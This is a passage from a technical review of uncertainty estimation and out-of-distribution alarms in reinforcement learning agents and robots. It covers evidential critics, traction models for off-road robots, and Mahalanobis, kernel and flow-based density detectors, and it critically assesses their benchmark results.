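The evidence at one state describes that state and action. It contains no term for how well the agent knows the states that come later, although the Q-value depends on all of them. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, supply the missing link:

u(s, a) = w(s, a) + γ² · average of u(s′, a′).

Here w is the local uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the reward and the next state. The average runs over the next states the agent expects and the actions its policy takes there. The discount factor is squared because u is a variance. For a task with bounded rewards in which no state recurs within an episode, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is at least as large as the variance of the Q-value given the data so far.

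Suppose an agent takes three well-practised steps to a state where its current policy selects an action the agent has barely tried. The local uncertainty is 0.1 at each of the first three steps and 100 at the fourth, which ends the episode.

| Step | Local uncertainty | Propagated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 96.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |

A score based on local evidence stays low until the fourth step, but the propagated score is high from the start because the value of the first action depends on what happens at the end.

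The agent should propagate variances rather than standard deviations, because only variances add along a path. In a chain of ten equally uncertain rewards that O'Donoghue and colleagues analyse, adding standard deviations overstates the uncertainty by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The original equation also gives only an upper bound on the variance. In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) derive a version that gives the exact variance under the additional assumption that the agent's uncertainty about one state's transitions is independent of its uncertainty about another's. In their small example, the exact variance is 15.7, while an earlier, already tightened bound gives 21.3.

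Most of this work concerns exploration. O'Donoghue and colleagues added a second output to a DQN to learn u and used it for Thompson sampling. Their agent beat one with ordinary random exploration on 51 of 57 Atari games. But propagation alone does not guarantee good exploration. Janz and colleagues prove that if an agent draws each Q-value independently, and all actions in a state have the same average value, it completes any given sequence of L actions with probability at most 2⁻ᴸ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten actions. The 2022 agent has a separate distribution for each state and action, so its epistemic sampling would probably have this weakness in tasks with rare rewards. CartPole and Acrobot give a reward at every step, so they wouldn't reveal it.

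For an alarm, local uncertainty more directly indicates whether the present input is unfamiliar. Propagated uncertainty indicates whether the agent's estimate of the long-term outcome is based on little experience, which can give an earlier warning. Neither can predict a fault such as a stuck engine, because both rely on transitions from training.

### Falling uncertainty during training

Charpentier and colleagues trained each kind of agent with five random seeds on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. They used the same encoder architecture for all agents on a task and chose the other settings by grid search. Most results appear as curves, from which readers can reliably tell only the direction and rough order.

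When the agents chose actions greedily except for some random ones, the four methods learned at a similar speed, though the ensemble's reward did not reliably stay high on CartPole. The posterior network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training, while that of the other three methods rose or did not settle.

This matches the first desideratum, but the study's measurements leave some doubt. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each uncertainty curve to run from 0 to 1, so an entropy that falls from 12.3 to 0.2 and one that falls from 12.3 to 12.2 both become a drop from 1 to 0. The curves therefore don't show whether the change was large enough to matter for an alarm.

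The states used to compute the curves also change during training. Early on, random actions make the pole fall in many ways. A trained agent keeps it close to upright and visits a much narrower range of states. A flow with a fixed budget can concentrate its evidence on those states, so uncertainty may fall because the agent has become more repetitive. Tracking uncertainty on one fixed set of states throughout training would separate this effect from learning.

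Dropout, the ensemble and the posterior network all learned faster with epistemic sampling than with aleatoric sampling. Deep kernel learning was left out of the comparison because it does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. On CartPole and LunarLander, epistemic sampling also led to fewer finished episodes during training, which Charpentier and colleagues count as a safety benefit because each finished episode means a failure and a restart. But aleatoric sampling is a weak baseline, as the example with Q-values of 50 and 48 illustrates. The result supports separating the two uncertainties when an agent explores, but provides little evidence about the quality of the pseudo-count.

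These tasks also do not test whether noise in the environment affects the score, because in CartPole and Acrobot the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Detecting pure noise

For the main OOD test, Charpentier and colleagues saved 20 checkpoints during each training run. They ran each checkpoint for ten episodes in the original task and ten in which random numbers replaced the state. At every step of the latter, they drew each coordinate of the state from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, regardless of the agent's earlier actions. The AUROC measures how well epistemic uncertainty separates the two sets.

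The posterior network and deep kernel learning scored very high in most settings, while dropout and the ensemble scored poorly. Charpentier and colleagues link this difference to the theorems about distant inputs, which cover only the posterior network and deep kernel learning. But the random states are not especially distant, since their coordinates mostly lie between −2 and 2.

Much simpler checks would also catch these states:

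- In CartPole, about 79 per cent of the random states exceed the 15-degree lean (0.26 radians) that ends an episode, so an agent could never have acted in them during training.
- In Acrobot, four of the six numbers are the cosines and sines of two joint angles. The squares of each pair must add up to 1, and random numbers almost never do.
- In LunarLander, both leg flags must be exactly 0 or 1. A normal distribution produces values such as 0.37.

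A high score in this test is therefore a minimum requirement, and it doesn't show whether the agent would detect a lander at an unusual but possible angle, or a sensor that repeats old readings. The failure of dropout and the ensemble is more informative because it shows that 80 networks can make similar predictions for states that make no physical sense. In CartPole, this may happen because a pole far from upright resembles a pole about to fall, and all the networks have learned that such states have a low value. Charpentier and colleagues did not test this explanation.

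The poor ensemble scores also contrast with those of Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's ensemble, which at its best detected a longer CartPole pole almost perfectly. The studies used different agents, altered environments and measures of disagreement, so comparing them does not show which of these factors matters.

### Gradually stronger perturbations

In the second group of tests, Charpentier and colleagues kept the original tasks but perturbed them with strength ε. At each strength, they sampled five random perturbations and averaged the reward and uncertainty over ten episodes.

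| Disturbed part | CartPole | Acrobot and LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| State | multiplied by 1 + x, where x is normal noise of strength ε | same |
| Action | force multiplied by 1 + x, with the same kind of noise | random action with probability ε/2 |
| Dynamics | physical parameters multiplied by 1 + x, where x lies between −ε and ε | same |

Every method earned less reward as the state and action perturbations grew. With perturbed dynamics, all methods kept a high reward when they used epistemic sampling. The posterior network and deep kernel learning consistently became more uncertain when states were perturbed, as a detector should. They were also the only methods that reliably raised their uncertainty in most cases across the types of perturbation. Perturbed actions were the hardest for every method.

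In videos of the LunarLander agent with state perturbations of strength 0.5, the lander avoided crashing, and the agent's uncertainty rose as the lander moved away from the landing zone. At strength 2, the uncertainty was much higher, especially just before the lander hit the ground. This timing is encouraging, but there are too few recorded flights to tell how often the warning would come early enough.

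The state test suits a posterior network particularly well because it multiplies a state by 1 + x, the same operation as multiplying by δ in the distance theorem. Real sensor faults are often different. For instance, a constant error in the tilt sensor changes a reading of zero, which multiplication would leave unchanged.

Perturbed actions are hard to detect for the same reason as a stuck engine. The score depends on the action the agent selects, not the one the environment carries out, so it can rise only once unfamiliar states follow. In Acrobot and LunarLander, randomly replacing actions also resembles the agent's own exploration. Because training begins with entirely random actions, the resulting states may be familiar, and low epistemic uncertainty might be correct even as the reward falls. An operator would still want an alarm, but it would have to detect poor performance or compare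 each transition with the expected one.

If an agent copes well with changed dynamics, such as a slightly heavier pole, higher uncertainty is accurate but may not justify handing over control. Charpentier and colleagues report average reward and average uncertainty for each setting. They do not test whether high uncertainty at a given moment predicts failure later in the same episode, as it would have to if used as an alarm.

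### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison or tested the same flow-based agent on harder tasks. Later evidential agents mostly use direct evidential networks instead. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) adds deep evidential regression to a Q-learning agent, and *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses an NIG distribution in an agent that learns its policy directly. Because both use direct evidential networks, their results cannot confirm or refute those of the posterior network.

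*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of uncertainty about Q-values. Its networks work more like an ensemble. Each of ten versions adds a fixed random function g to a trainable network, and disagreement between the versions measures uncertainty. Training should cancel g in states the agent has visited and leave it in place elsewhere.

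Ordinary TD learning interferes with this. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that it is equivalent to training the network on an altered reward,

r + γ · g(s′, a′) − g(s, a).

If the true reward is 1 and the random function g is −3 in the first state and 5 in the next, the network receives 1 + 4.95 + 3 = 8.95, so g adds noise to the reward. The proposed remedy splits the value function into separate networks. One learns the expected reward, another cancels g in visited states, and a third passes any remaining uncertainty back to earlier states. This gives the agent both a local and a propagated estimate of uncertainty.

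The test task requires a cart to swing a pole upright. Data came from a partly trained policy. A kernel density estimate, which adds up small bumps centred on the visited states, determined which of a fixed set of states counted as unfamiliar. The split networks had a higher AUROC than ordinary TD learning, and their uncertainty tracked errors in the Q-values more closely. Because the labels depend on a density estimate, a detector that also measures density would have an advantage. The test is still harder than one that uses random noise, because the unfamiliar inputs are states of the task itself.

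Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not include a posterior network, and their result doesn't transfer directly to one because its prior is a constant rather than a random function. But the 2022 agent also trains its values and its evidence on a single TD error, and the CartPole target of 40.6 instead of 80.2 is a similar leak.

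## Evidential outputs in critics, policies and terrain models

The 2022 agent attached evidence to its Q-values. A narrower quantity can be more useful for an alarm, such as the chance that the next action will break something or the grip of the ground ahead. Other researchers have built evidential outputs for these quantities, and some of their systems have run on real robots. Most of the systems use direct evidential networks, but the two terrain models at the end of this section are posterior networks.

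### A critic that estimates danger

The fullest recent test is *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), in which a robot arm learns by trial and error. The arm's ordinary policy proposes each action, and a second network, the safety critic, estimates how dangerous that action is in the current state before the arm moves. If the critic predicts danger or has too little evidence, a separate recovery policy takes over.

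The critic learns much as a Q-network does, but from safety violations instead of rewards. A label c is 1 if a step breaks a safety rule, for example by dropping a part or pressing too hard, and 0 otherwise. The TD target is

y = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q_risk(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's next action and γ is 0.99. The factor 1 − c ends the calculation at the first violation, so y stays between 0 and 1 and acts as a discounted probability of a future violation. If a violation is certain to happen in 20 steps, the risk is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

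A normal distribution over y would give some probability to risks below 0 or above 1. Shithil and Liu therefore train the critic on the logit, log(y / (1 − y)), which can take any value. They first clip y to the range 0.01 to 0.99, because the logits of 0 and 1 are infinite. A risk of 0.82 becomes 1.5, and the clipping limits become −4.6 and 4.6.

For each state and action, the critic outputs the four parameters of an NIG distribution over this logit. The predicted mean, converted back to a probability, is the risk estimate, and the usual formula gives the epistemic variance. The critic uses the deep evidential regression loss, so the likelihood again does not determine how much of the uncertainty comes from noise and how much from lack of data.

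As in the lander's gusty region, the regulariser may also lower the evidence where outcomes vary, even if data is plentiful. Near the edge of failure, similar actions sometimes end in a violation and sometimes don't, so their targets can differ by up to nine logits. The extra caution may be welcome there, but the low evidence would not mean that the arm lacked experience of the state.

The critic consists of two networks with the same structure. The system takes the higher of their two risk estimates and the higher of their two variances, and hands over to the recovery policy if

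risk ≥ τ_risk or epistemic variance ≥ τ_epi.

For the task of plugging in a USB connector, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for variance. Suppose the networks estimate risks of 0.30 and 0.50, with variances of 0.20 and 0.60. The combined risk of 0.50 is below its threshold, but the combined variance of 0.60 is above its threshold, so the recovery policy takes over because of the uncertainty alone.

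The variance is measured in logits, so how much a variance of 0.45 matters in practice depends on the risk. One standard deviation (0.67) either way covers risks from 0.34 to 0.66 around a risk of 0.5, but only 0.005 to 0.019 around a risk of 0.01. The arm still hands over control in the second case, even though the range is narrow.

The recovery policy learned from demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from near-failures, including 200 for the USB task. Its reward is the negative of the predicted risk and contains no term for uncertainty. In a truly unfamiliar state, the recovery policy may have as little relevant training data as the policy it replaces.

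### Missed failures in changed scenes

Shithil and Liu used two simulated tasks and one real one. In simulation, a robot arm either pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one or carries a nut to a peg. In the real task, a Franka arm plugs a USB connector into a motherboard. The critic receives two camera images and measurements such as the gripper's position and speed. To create a distribution shift, they moved the cameras and objects in simulation, and added distracting objects and rearranged the cables for the real arm.

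The test measured how well the critic distinguished trajectories that ended in a violation from safe ones. It covered both familiar and changed scenes, but it did not measure whether the critic could tell those scenes apart. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe trajectories the critic identifies and the share of safe ones it classifies as safe, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and scene | SEVI: unsafe caught | SEVI: safe left alone | SEVI: balanced accuracy | Ensemble: balanced accuracy | Single-estimate critic: balanced accuracy |
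|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, familiar | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Blocks, changed | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Nut, familiar | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Nut, changed | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| USB, familiar | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| USB, changed | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The ensemble has five critics, and the single-estimate critic outputs a risk with no measure of uncertainty. SEVI has the highest balanced accuracy in every row, but in the changed scenes it caught only 57 per cent of the unsafe USB trajectories and 48 per cent of the unsafe nut trajectories. Dropout caught 55 per cent of the unsafe nut trajectories but also stopped 46 per cent of the safe ones.

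In the USB results, the critic flagged fewer unsafe trajectories after the change of scene (57 per cent, down from 82) and fewer safe ones (9 per cent, down from 14), although an unfamiliar scene should raise epistemic uncertainty and so cause more alarms, including false ones. Shithil and Liu measured the change by Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance from the average familiar example by the spread of familiar examples. In the critic's latent space, the changed scenes lay more than 8.5 from that average, compared with about 1.2 for a typical familiar scene. The shift was therefore clear in the latent vectors, even though the evidential output raised too few alarms.

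The choice of thresholds may be part of the problem. Shithil and Liu set fixed thresholds for each task using 50 successful and 50 failed trajectories. On the USB task, the uncertainty ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.94 in the changed scenes against 0.89 for the ensemble, but its average precision was only 0.39. This combination is typical when the cases to detect are rare and many of the flagged ones are false alarms. Moving both thresholds by 20 per cent changed the task success rate by less than 9 per cent on every task, but it is unclear how many more failures the critic would have caught or missed.

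The contribution of uncertainty to these scores is also hard to isolate. A version of SEVI that used only the risk estimate had a balanced accuracy of 0.59 in the changed USB scenes, against 0.74 for the full system. But adding an uncertainty test to the same critic can only add alarms, so the share of safe trajectories that raise no alarm should stay the same or fall. Instead, it rose in all six rows, including from 0.64 to 0.91 in the changed USB scenes, so the two versions must also have differed in their risk thresholds or their training.

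On the real arm, SEVI took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, dropout with ten passes took 4.2, and the ensemble took 8.2. The arm takes ten actions a second, so even the ensemble would use about 8 per cent of the 100 milliseconds available for each. SEVI's speed advantage matters more for faster controllers or larger networks.

### Fewer accidents during training

The more practical test counted accidents while the arm learned the USB task. Each method had three training sessions of three hours, and the table gives the averages.

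| Safety method | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Single-estimate critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The evidential critic's risk estimate is little better than an ordinary one, and most of the improvement comes from letting uncertainty also trigger the recovery policy. Across the three tasks, this combined rule led to 24 per cent fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31 per cent fewer than uncertainty alone. Uncertainty works poorly alone because unfamiliar actions are often harmless and familiar ones can be dangerous. The gains over the single-estimate critic were smaller in simulation, where unsafe events fell from 220 to 154 with the blocks and from 358 to 310 with the nut.

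These training runs did not include an ensemble, so only the prediction test supports SEVI's advantage over ensembles. The runs also did not use the changed scenes. The unfamiliar states came from the arm's own exploration, which is a milder test than a new cable layout.

Shithil and Liu also checked whether the uncertainty falls as data accumulate. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failed trajectories from one place where the arm gets stuck between two ports, and tested each critic on the same 50 other trajectories from that place. Epistemic uncertainty consistently fell with more training data. This is encouraging because Shen and colleagues found that the uncertainty of evidential image classifiers barely changed as the training set grew. However, extra data from a poorly covered region also makes predictions there more accurate, and the regulariser removes less evidence where errors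 are small. The uncertainty may therefore fall as coverage improves without directly measuring the amount of data.

### Evidence as a guide to exploration

In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts and colleagues use evidence to choose actions during training. Their agent, CEQR-DQN, uses quantile regression to predict the distribution of an action's return (the discounted sum of future rewards), whereas an ordinary DQN predicts only the mean. The network outputs 50 quantiles for each action, where a quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls.

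A second output layer produces NIG parameters for the 5th and 95th percentiles of the return. The gap between the two predicted percentiles measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the sum of their epistemic standard deviations measures epistemic uncertainty. For example, if the percentiles are 4 and 10, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7, the aleatoric uncertainty is 6 and the epistemic uncertainty is 1.2. The agent averages both uncertainties over 50 estimates of each percentile, then chooses an action by Thompson sampling, with a spread that depends on the epistemic uncertainty. The multiplier that sets this spread ranges from 0.0002 to 0.01 across five games, so an uncertainty of 1.2 doesn't mean the same thing in every task.

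CEQR-DQN also borrows from conformal prediction, which uses calibration data to make an interval wide enough to contain a chosen share of true values. Stutts and colleagues add terms to the loss that push the interval between the two percentiles towards covering 90 per cent of the TD targets while keeping it narrow. The conformal guarantee requires new data to resemble the calibration data. They acknowledge that it may not hold in reinforcement learning, since coverage would fall sharply if an agent kept exploring unfamiliar paths. The calibration would therefore help an out-of-distribution alarm least in unfamiliar states, where the alarm is most needed.

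The study's only OOD experiment is a regression problem with one input and no agent. The network learned a noisy curve for inputs between −3 and 3 and was tested beyond that range. Its uncertainty was moderate inside the range and much higher outside, as it should be, but coverage fell below the intended 90 per cent. The experiment resembles the cubic-curve test of deep evidential regression and has the same limitation, which is that performance on a smooth curve with a single input is weak evidence of how a network extrapolates from images or eight physical measurements.

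The other results are scores on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. CEQR-DQN's best episode beat that of an earlier uncertainty-aware agent, UA-DQN, in four of the five games. In Seaquest, it scored 199 against 95. However, Stutts and colleagues tuned the multiplier separately for each game, while UA-DQN kept a single value. They also switched off "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one, because they interfered with calibration. Sticky actions closely resemble an intermittent actuator fault, so the experiments exclude a disturbance that an alarm would need to handle.

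An independent rerun by Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, gave more mixed results. With both agents trained with ten random seeds, CEQR-DQN had the higher average reward in three of the five MinAtar games but in only one of four smaller tasks.

Rajakrishnan and colleagues use CEQR-DQN's epistemic uncertainty to choose which transitions the agent replays more often. Each transition enters the replay buffer once, or twice if its reward is positive and its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts near the top of the uncertainties recorded so far and declines during training. This raised the average reward from 222 to 258 in Space Invaders, for instance, but made little difference in Freeway. In MountainCar, every step has a negative reward, so no transition is copied and the agent should perform like CEQR-DQN.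 But its average was 16 to 18 points lower, which suggests how much scores can vary by chance. Copying transitions would also complicate an out-of-distribution alarm, because the network would train on one experience as if it were two.

*Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* also uses evidence for exploration. Its agent learns a policy directly, with a critic that predicts the value of each state with an NIG distribution. The critic's variance is used to calculate the uncertainty of each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The agent receives a bonus for actions whose advantage is uncertain. Two simulated walking robots had to keep learning while the floor's friction changed every 500,000 steps, or while some joints lost and regained power. In the friction tests, the average return over training was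 2,406 for the ordinary agent, 2,658 with an evidential critic and 2,962 when the better of two exploration bonuses was added.

These returns do not show that the critic detected the change. It receives only the robot's state, so a change in friction does not immediately alter its output for a given state. The uncertainty can rise only when the robot reaches unusual states or further training alters the network. The bonus also combines aleatoric and epistemic variance, and the study did not check whether the uncertainties were calibrated. Neither this agent nor the replay method was tested as an alarm.

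### Flagging unfamiliar terrain

An off-road robot can use evidence while planning its route. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) predicts traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it commands. A value of 1 means no slip, and 0 means the robot is stuck. The network receives a small patch of a map with the height of the ground and labels such as "grass" or "bush", and outputs a probability for each of several traction ranges.

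EVORA follows NatPN's design, with a radial flow for the density and a flat Dirichlet prior. Its only addition to the loss is the squared earth mover's distance, which penalises a prediction more when it puts probability far from the correct range. If the first of three ranges is correct, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the same cross-entropy, but their squared distances are 0.25 and 0.5.

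To flag unfamiliar terrain, the system rescales the latent density so that 0 corresponds to the lowest density in the training data and 1 to the highest. At the most lenient setting, it flags only patches that score below 0. That cutoff depends on one training patch, the one with the lowest density, so a mapping error in that patch could leave a lot of unfamiliar terrain unflagged. A higher threshold flags more terrain, including some from the training data.

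The planner simulates many possible routes and treats noisy and unfamiliar terrain differently. For noisy terrain, it assumes the average traction over the worst share of outcomes. For example, if a bush gives a traction of 0.1 with probability 0.3 and 0.9 otherwise, the ordinary average is 0.66, but the average over the worst half of outcomes is 0.42, so the planner would cross the bush only if the shortcut saved enough time. Predicted traction is unreliable on unfamiliar terrain, so the planner adds a large penalty to any route that crosses such terrain.

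Cai and colleagues first tested detection on synthetic terrain, where they knew which heights and slopes were missing from the training maps. The AUROC was 0.834 when they trained the traction predictor and the flow together with the new loss, 0.802 with an ordinary version of the loss, and 0.665 when they trained the flow separately. Most of the gain therefore came from joint training. This suggests that adding a flow to a finished agent may give worse detection, although PostNet's results on this point were mixed.

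The next test used maps of two real forests, one for training and one for simulated driving. Avoiding flagged terrain raised the success rate by as much as 30 per cent, but the routes took longer. The researchers chose two routes through the most unfamiliar parts of the forest, so the average benefit would probably be smaller. The system also wrongly flagged one area of mulch, even though the training forest contained mulch, because the map had gaps around that area.

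A four-legged Spot robot used a network trained on five minutes of walking to navigate much taller vegetation than in the training data. When the robot avoided terrain to which the network assigned low density, it completed six trips without help. Without this avoidance, it was slower and sometimes got stuck, and a person had to steer it out. Six trips are too few to estimate a failure rate, but this is a rare case of a posterior network's density changing what a physical robot does.

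Labeling errors can keep the system from detecting unfamiliar terrain. A separate network assigns the labels from camera images, and Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail if lighting or seasons change too much. If that network labels an unknown surface as short grass, the encoder receives a familiar patch and the density stays high. The effect is the same as feature collapse, except that the information is lost before it reaches the encoder.

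### When unfamiliar terrain is safe to cross

Unfamiliar ground isn't necessarily bad, and avoiding it has drawbacks. *PIETRA* (Cai, Queeney and colleagues, 2024) keeps EVORA's density but replaces the flat prior with a simple physical model. For vegetation, traction falls linearly from 1 at zero height to 0 at 0.2 metres. For bare ground, it falls as the slope increases. The model also estimates the robot's roll and pitch from the terrain heights under its wheels.

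The prior from the physical model has the weight of about 12 imaginary observations. Suppose the network predicts an average traction of 0.8 and the physical model predicts 0.4. With evidence of 120, the combined estimate is (12 × 0.4 + 120 × 0.8) / 132 ≈ 0.76. With evidence of 1, it is about 0.43. The system needs no alarm threshold, because the estimate moves gradually toward the physical model's prediction as the evidence falls. PIETRA also adds a loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to the physical model's.

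A simulated robot drove over rocky ground. The networks trained only on the smoother half of the training terrain, and rougher terrain counted as unfamiliar. The table gives the prediction error (lower is better).

| Model | Familiar terrain | Unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|
| PIETRA | 2.68 | 2.78 |
| EVORA with the physical prior only | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| EVORA, switching to physics below a density threshold | 2.72 | 2.95 |
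| Ordinary network | 2.74 | 3.08 |
| Physical model alone | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| EVORA | 2.72 | 3.35 |

On unfamiliar terrain, EVORA was less accurate than an ordinary network with no uncertainty estimate, because its flat prior, which makes every traction equally likely, was a worse guess than the ordinary network's extrapolation. Falling back to a prior improves a prediction only if the prior is a reasonable guess. Changing gradually to the physical model worked better than switching suddenly at a threshold, perhaps because the network's predictions are still useful on terrain only slightly rougher than its training data.

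The hardware test used a small car trained for ten minutes on flat concrete and turf. The car then had to reach a goal past tall artificial bushes and a ramp, with 20 runs per method. PIETRA failed once, when the car drove off the side of the ramp too early. EVORA failed three times because it steered widely around the bushes and ramp and left the arena. It had correctly flagged them as unfamiliar, but the car could often have crossed them. The physical model alone failed four times, partly because it overestimated the grip of the concrete, which the other two systems had learned from data. The difference between one failure and three is small for 20 runs, but EVORA's wide turns show how correctly detecting unfamiliar terrain can lead to a worse outcome.

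### What each pseudo-count refers to

The word "evidence" covers different quantities in these systems, and so does an alarm based on it.

| System | Prediction that the evidence supports | Response to low evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SEVI | discounted chance of a safety violation | hand over to a recovery policy |
| CEQR-DQN | return of each action | explore more |
| Uncertainty-driven replay | return of each action | store rewarded transitions twice |
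| Evidential PPO | value of a state, and through it the advantage | explore more |
| EVORA | traction of a patch of ground | avoid the patch |
| PIETRA | traction, roll and pitch | rely on the physical model |

Traction is the easiest of these to interpret. The robot measures it directly as it drives, and the grip of a patch doesn't depend on where the robot plans to go next, so evidence about traction goes out of date mainly when the ground or the robot changes. Risk, return and value depend on later actions, and their TD targets include the network's own estimates. A change in the policy can therefore make old evidence about them misleading even in a familiar state.

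The evidence in these systems is clear but depends on limited inputs. A robot with a worn tyre can slip on ordinary grass while EVORA's evidence stays high, because the network receives information only about the ground. SEVI's critic also takes the proposed action as input, so it can flag a strange movement in an ordinary scene. But none of these systems compares the predicted outcome of an action with the actual one when it computes its evidence, so a motor that doesn't respond to commands is as hard for them to detect as the lander's stuck engine.

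## Detectors that score density alone

The systems described so far tie their evidence to a prediction, so engineers have to train them as part of a critic, policy or terrain model. A density detector doesn't need a prediction, because engineers only fit a model of how familiar inputs are distributed and flag any input with a low density. Unlike a posterior network, the detector doesn't combine the density with a prior.

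The main advantage is that engineers can add the detector to an agent that is already trained. They run the frozen agent in its familiar environment, record its inputs and fit the density to them. Noisy outcomes also do not directly affect the score, so a gusty region that the lander has often visited still counts as familiar.

Scoring density alone loses the link between density and the agent's value estimates and actions. When the density falls, an agent with a separate detector keeps its old Q-values instead of moving them towards a prior, and it acts on them unless an alarm stops it. The score is also the same for every action unless the density model includes the action. A density model over camera images might give a new carpet and a missing floor the same score, although only the missing floor changes the value of driving forward.

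### A Gaussian for each action

MDX, from *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), uses one of the simplest density models. It groups familiar states by the action the policy takes in them and fits a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution to each group. The model works on f(s), the activations just before the policy network's output layer. For each action a, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

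Dₐ²(s) = (f(s) − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f(s) − μₐ),

where μₐ is the group's mean and Σₐ its covariance matrix. The OOD score is the smallest of these distances, so a state counts as unfamiliar only if it is far from the groups for all actions.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, and the main-engine group has a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (4, 0) has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4. The point (2, 2) is closer to the mean in a straight line, but its squared distance is 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17, because the second feature is rarely that far from zero. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 95 per cent of the group falls below 5.99. Engineers can set the threshold there without any unfamiliar examples, and it accepts (4, 0) and flags (2, 2), assuming no other group is closer to (2, 2).

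A few odd training samples can distort the fit. If 99 readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a sensor glitch adds a reading of 50, the standard deviation rises to about 5. A new reading of 8 is then only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean instead of 8. MDX has a robust version that limits the influence of such samples when estimating the centre and spread. Another version uses conformal inference to set the threshold without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

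An earlier version, *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tested the idea on six Atari games. The abnormal observations were frames with random noise, frames altered to mislead the policy, and frames from another environment. The published version adds classic control tasks and driving scenarios, and Zhang and colleagues report that the method is effective in all these settings. The Atari tests resemble image classification tests because each anomaly changes how a single frame looks. A stuck joystick would leave every frame looking normal, so success on these tests is little evidence that the method can detect engine faults.

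MDX depends on features that the policy learned for choosing actions, so feature collapse can hide a fault. It also assumes a small set of actions. A robot arm's continuous torques have no natural groups, so engineers would have to divide them into ranges or fit a single Gaussian.

The Gaussian shape is a further restriction. The lander might fire its left engine both high up, to correct its course, and just above the pad, to straighten up. If these states form two clusters, centred at −2 and 2 on some feature, the fitted Gaussian peaks at 0, so the detector would score a region the agent has never visited as the most familiar.

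### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation makes no assumption about the overall shape. It places a small bump on each of the N familiar inputs xᵢ and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/N) Σ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²).

Here d is the number of dimensions and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of each bump. The method needs no training, but its results depend heavily on h. The table uses two familiar values, −2 and 2, and leaves out the constant factor, which doesn't affect the comparison within a row.

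| Bandwidth h | Density at 2 (familiar) | Density at 0 (in the gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The estimate correctly assigns almost no density to the gap when the bumps are narrow, but wide bumps overlap there and give the gap too much density, as the single Gaussian does.

The method suits agents with a short state vector, as in the cart-pole test by Diaz-Bone and colleagues. Engineers can also apply it to whole transitions, which might reveal a delayed sensor or an engine that doesn't respond. A transition for the lander has 20 numbers, with eight for each of the two states and four to encode the action.

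The estimate becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. Two random draws from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 apart. With h = 1, the bump around one draw has shrunk by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ at that distance. Even an ordinary new input looks isolated, and widening the bumps blurs the gaps that the detector should find. Each decision also requires a comparison with every stored input, so the computation grows with the size of the dataset. Using a single bandwidth for all coordinates also makes the estimate depend on their units. For example, changing an angle from radians to degrees makes differences in angle count 57 times as much. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this problem, because the covariance matrix adjusts for the units.

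### False bridges between clusters

A normalising flow can model complicated distributions in higher dimensions, and it runs in one pass without storing the training data. Its weakness is usually that its base distribution has a single peak. The flow's map is continuous and invertible, so it can bend and stretch this distribution but can't split it into disconnected regions.

Suppose the familiar data form two clusters with an empty gap of width 4 between them. The flow has to map the points between the two halves of its base distribution into the gap, which creates a bridge of false density between the clusters. If it stretches an interval of width 0.01 at the centre of a standard normal distribution across the gap, the gap receives a probability of about 0.004, or a density of about 0.001. That already requires stretching the interval by a factor of 400. Removing the bridge completely would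 take infinite stretching, and extreme stretching makes training unstable. In several dimensions, these bridges are thin filaments. A lander's leg flag, for example, is always 0 or 1, so a failing contact switch that reports 0.5 could fall on a bridge and pass as familiar.

The posterior networks described earlier have the same potential problem because they also use continuous flows with a normal base. PostNet reduces the problem by fitting a separate flow to each class, as long as each class forms one cluster. NatPN fits all the data with a single flow.

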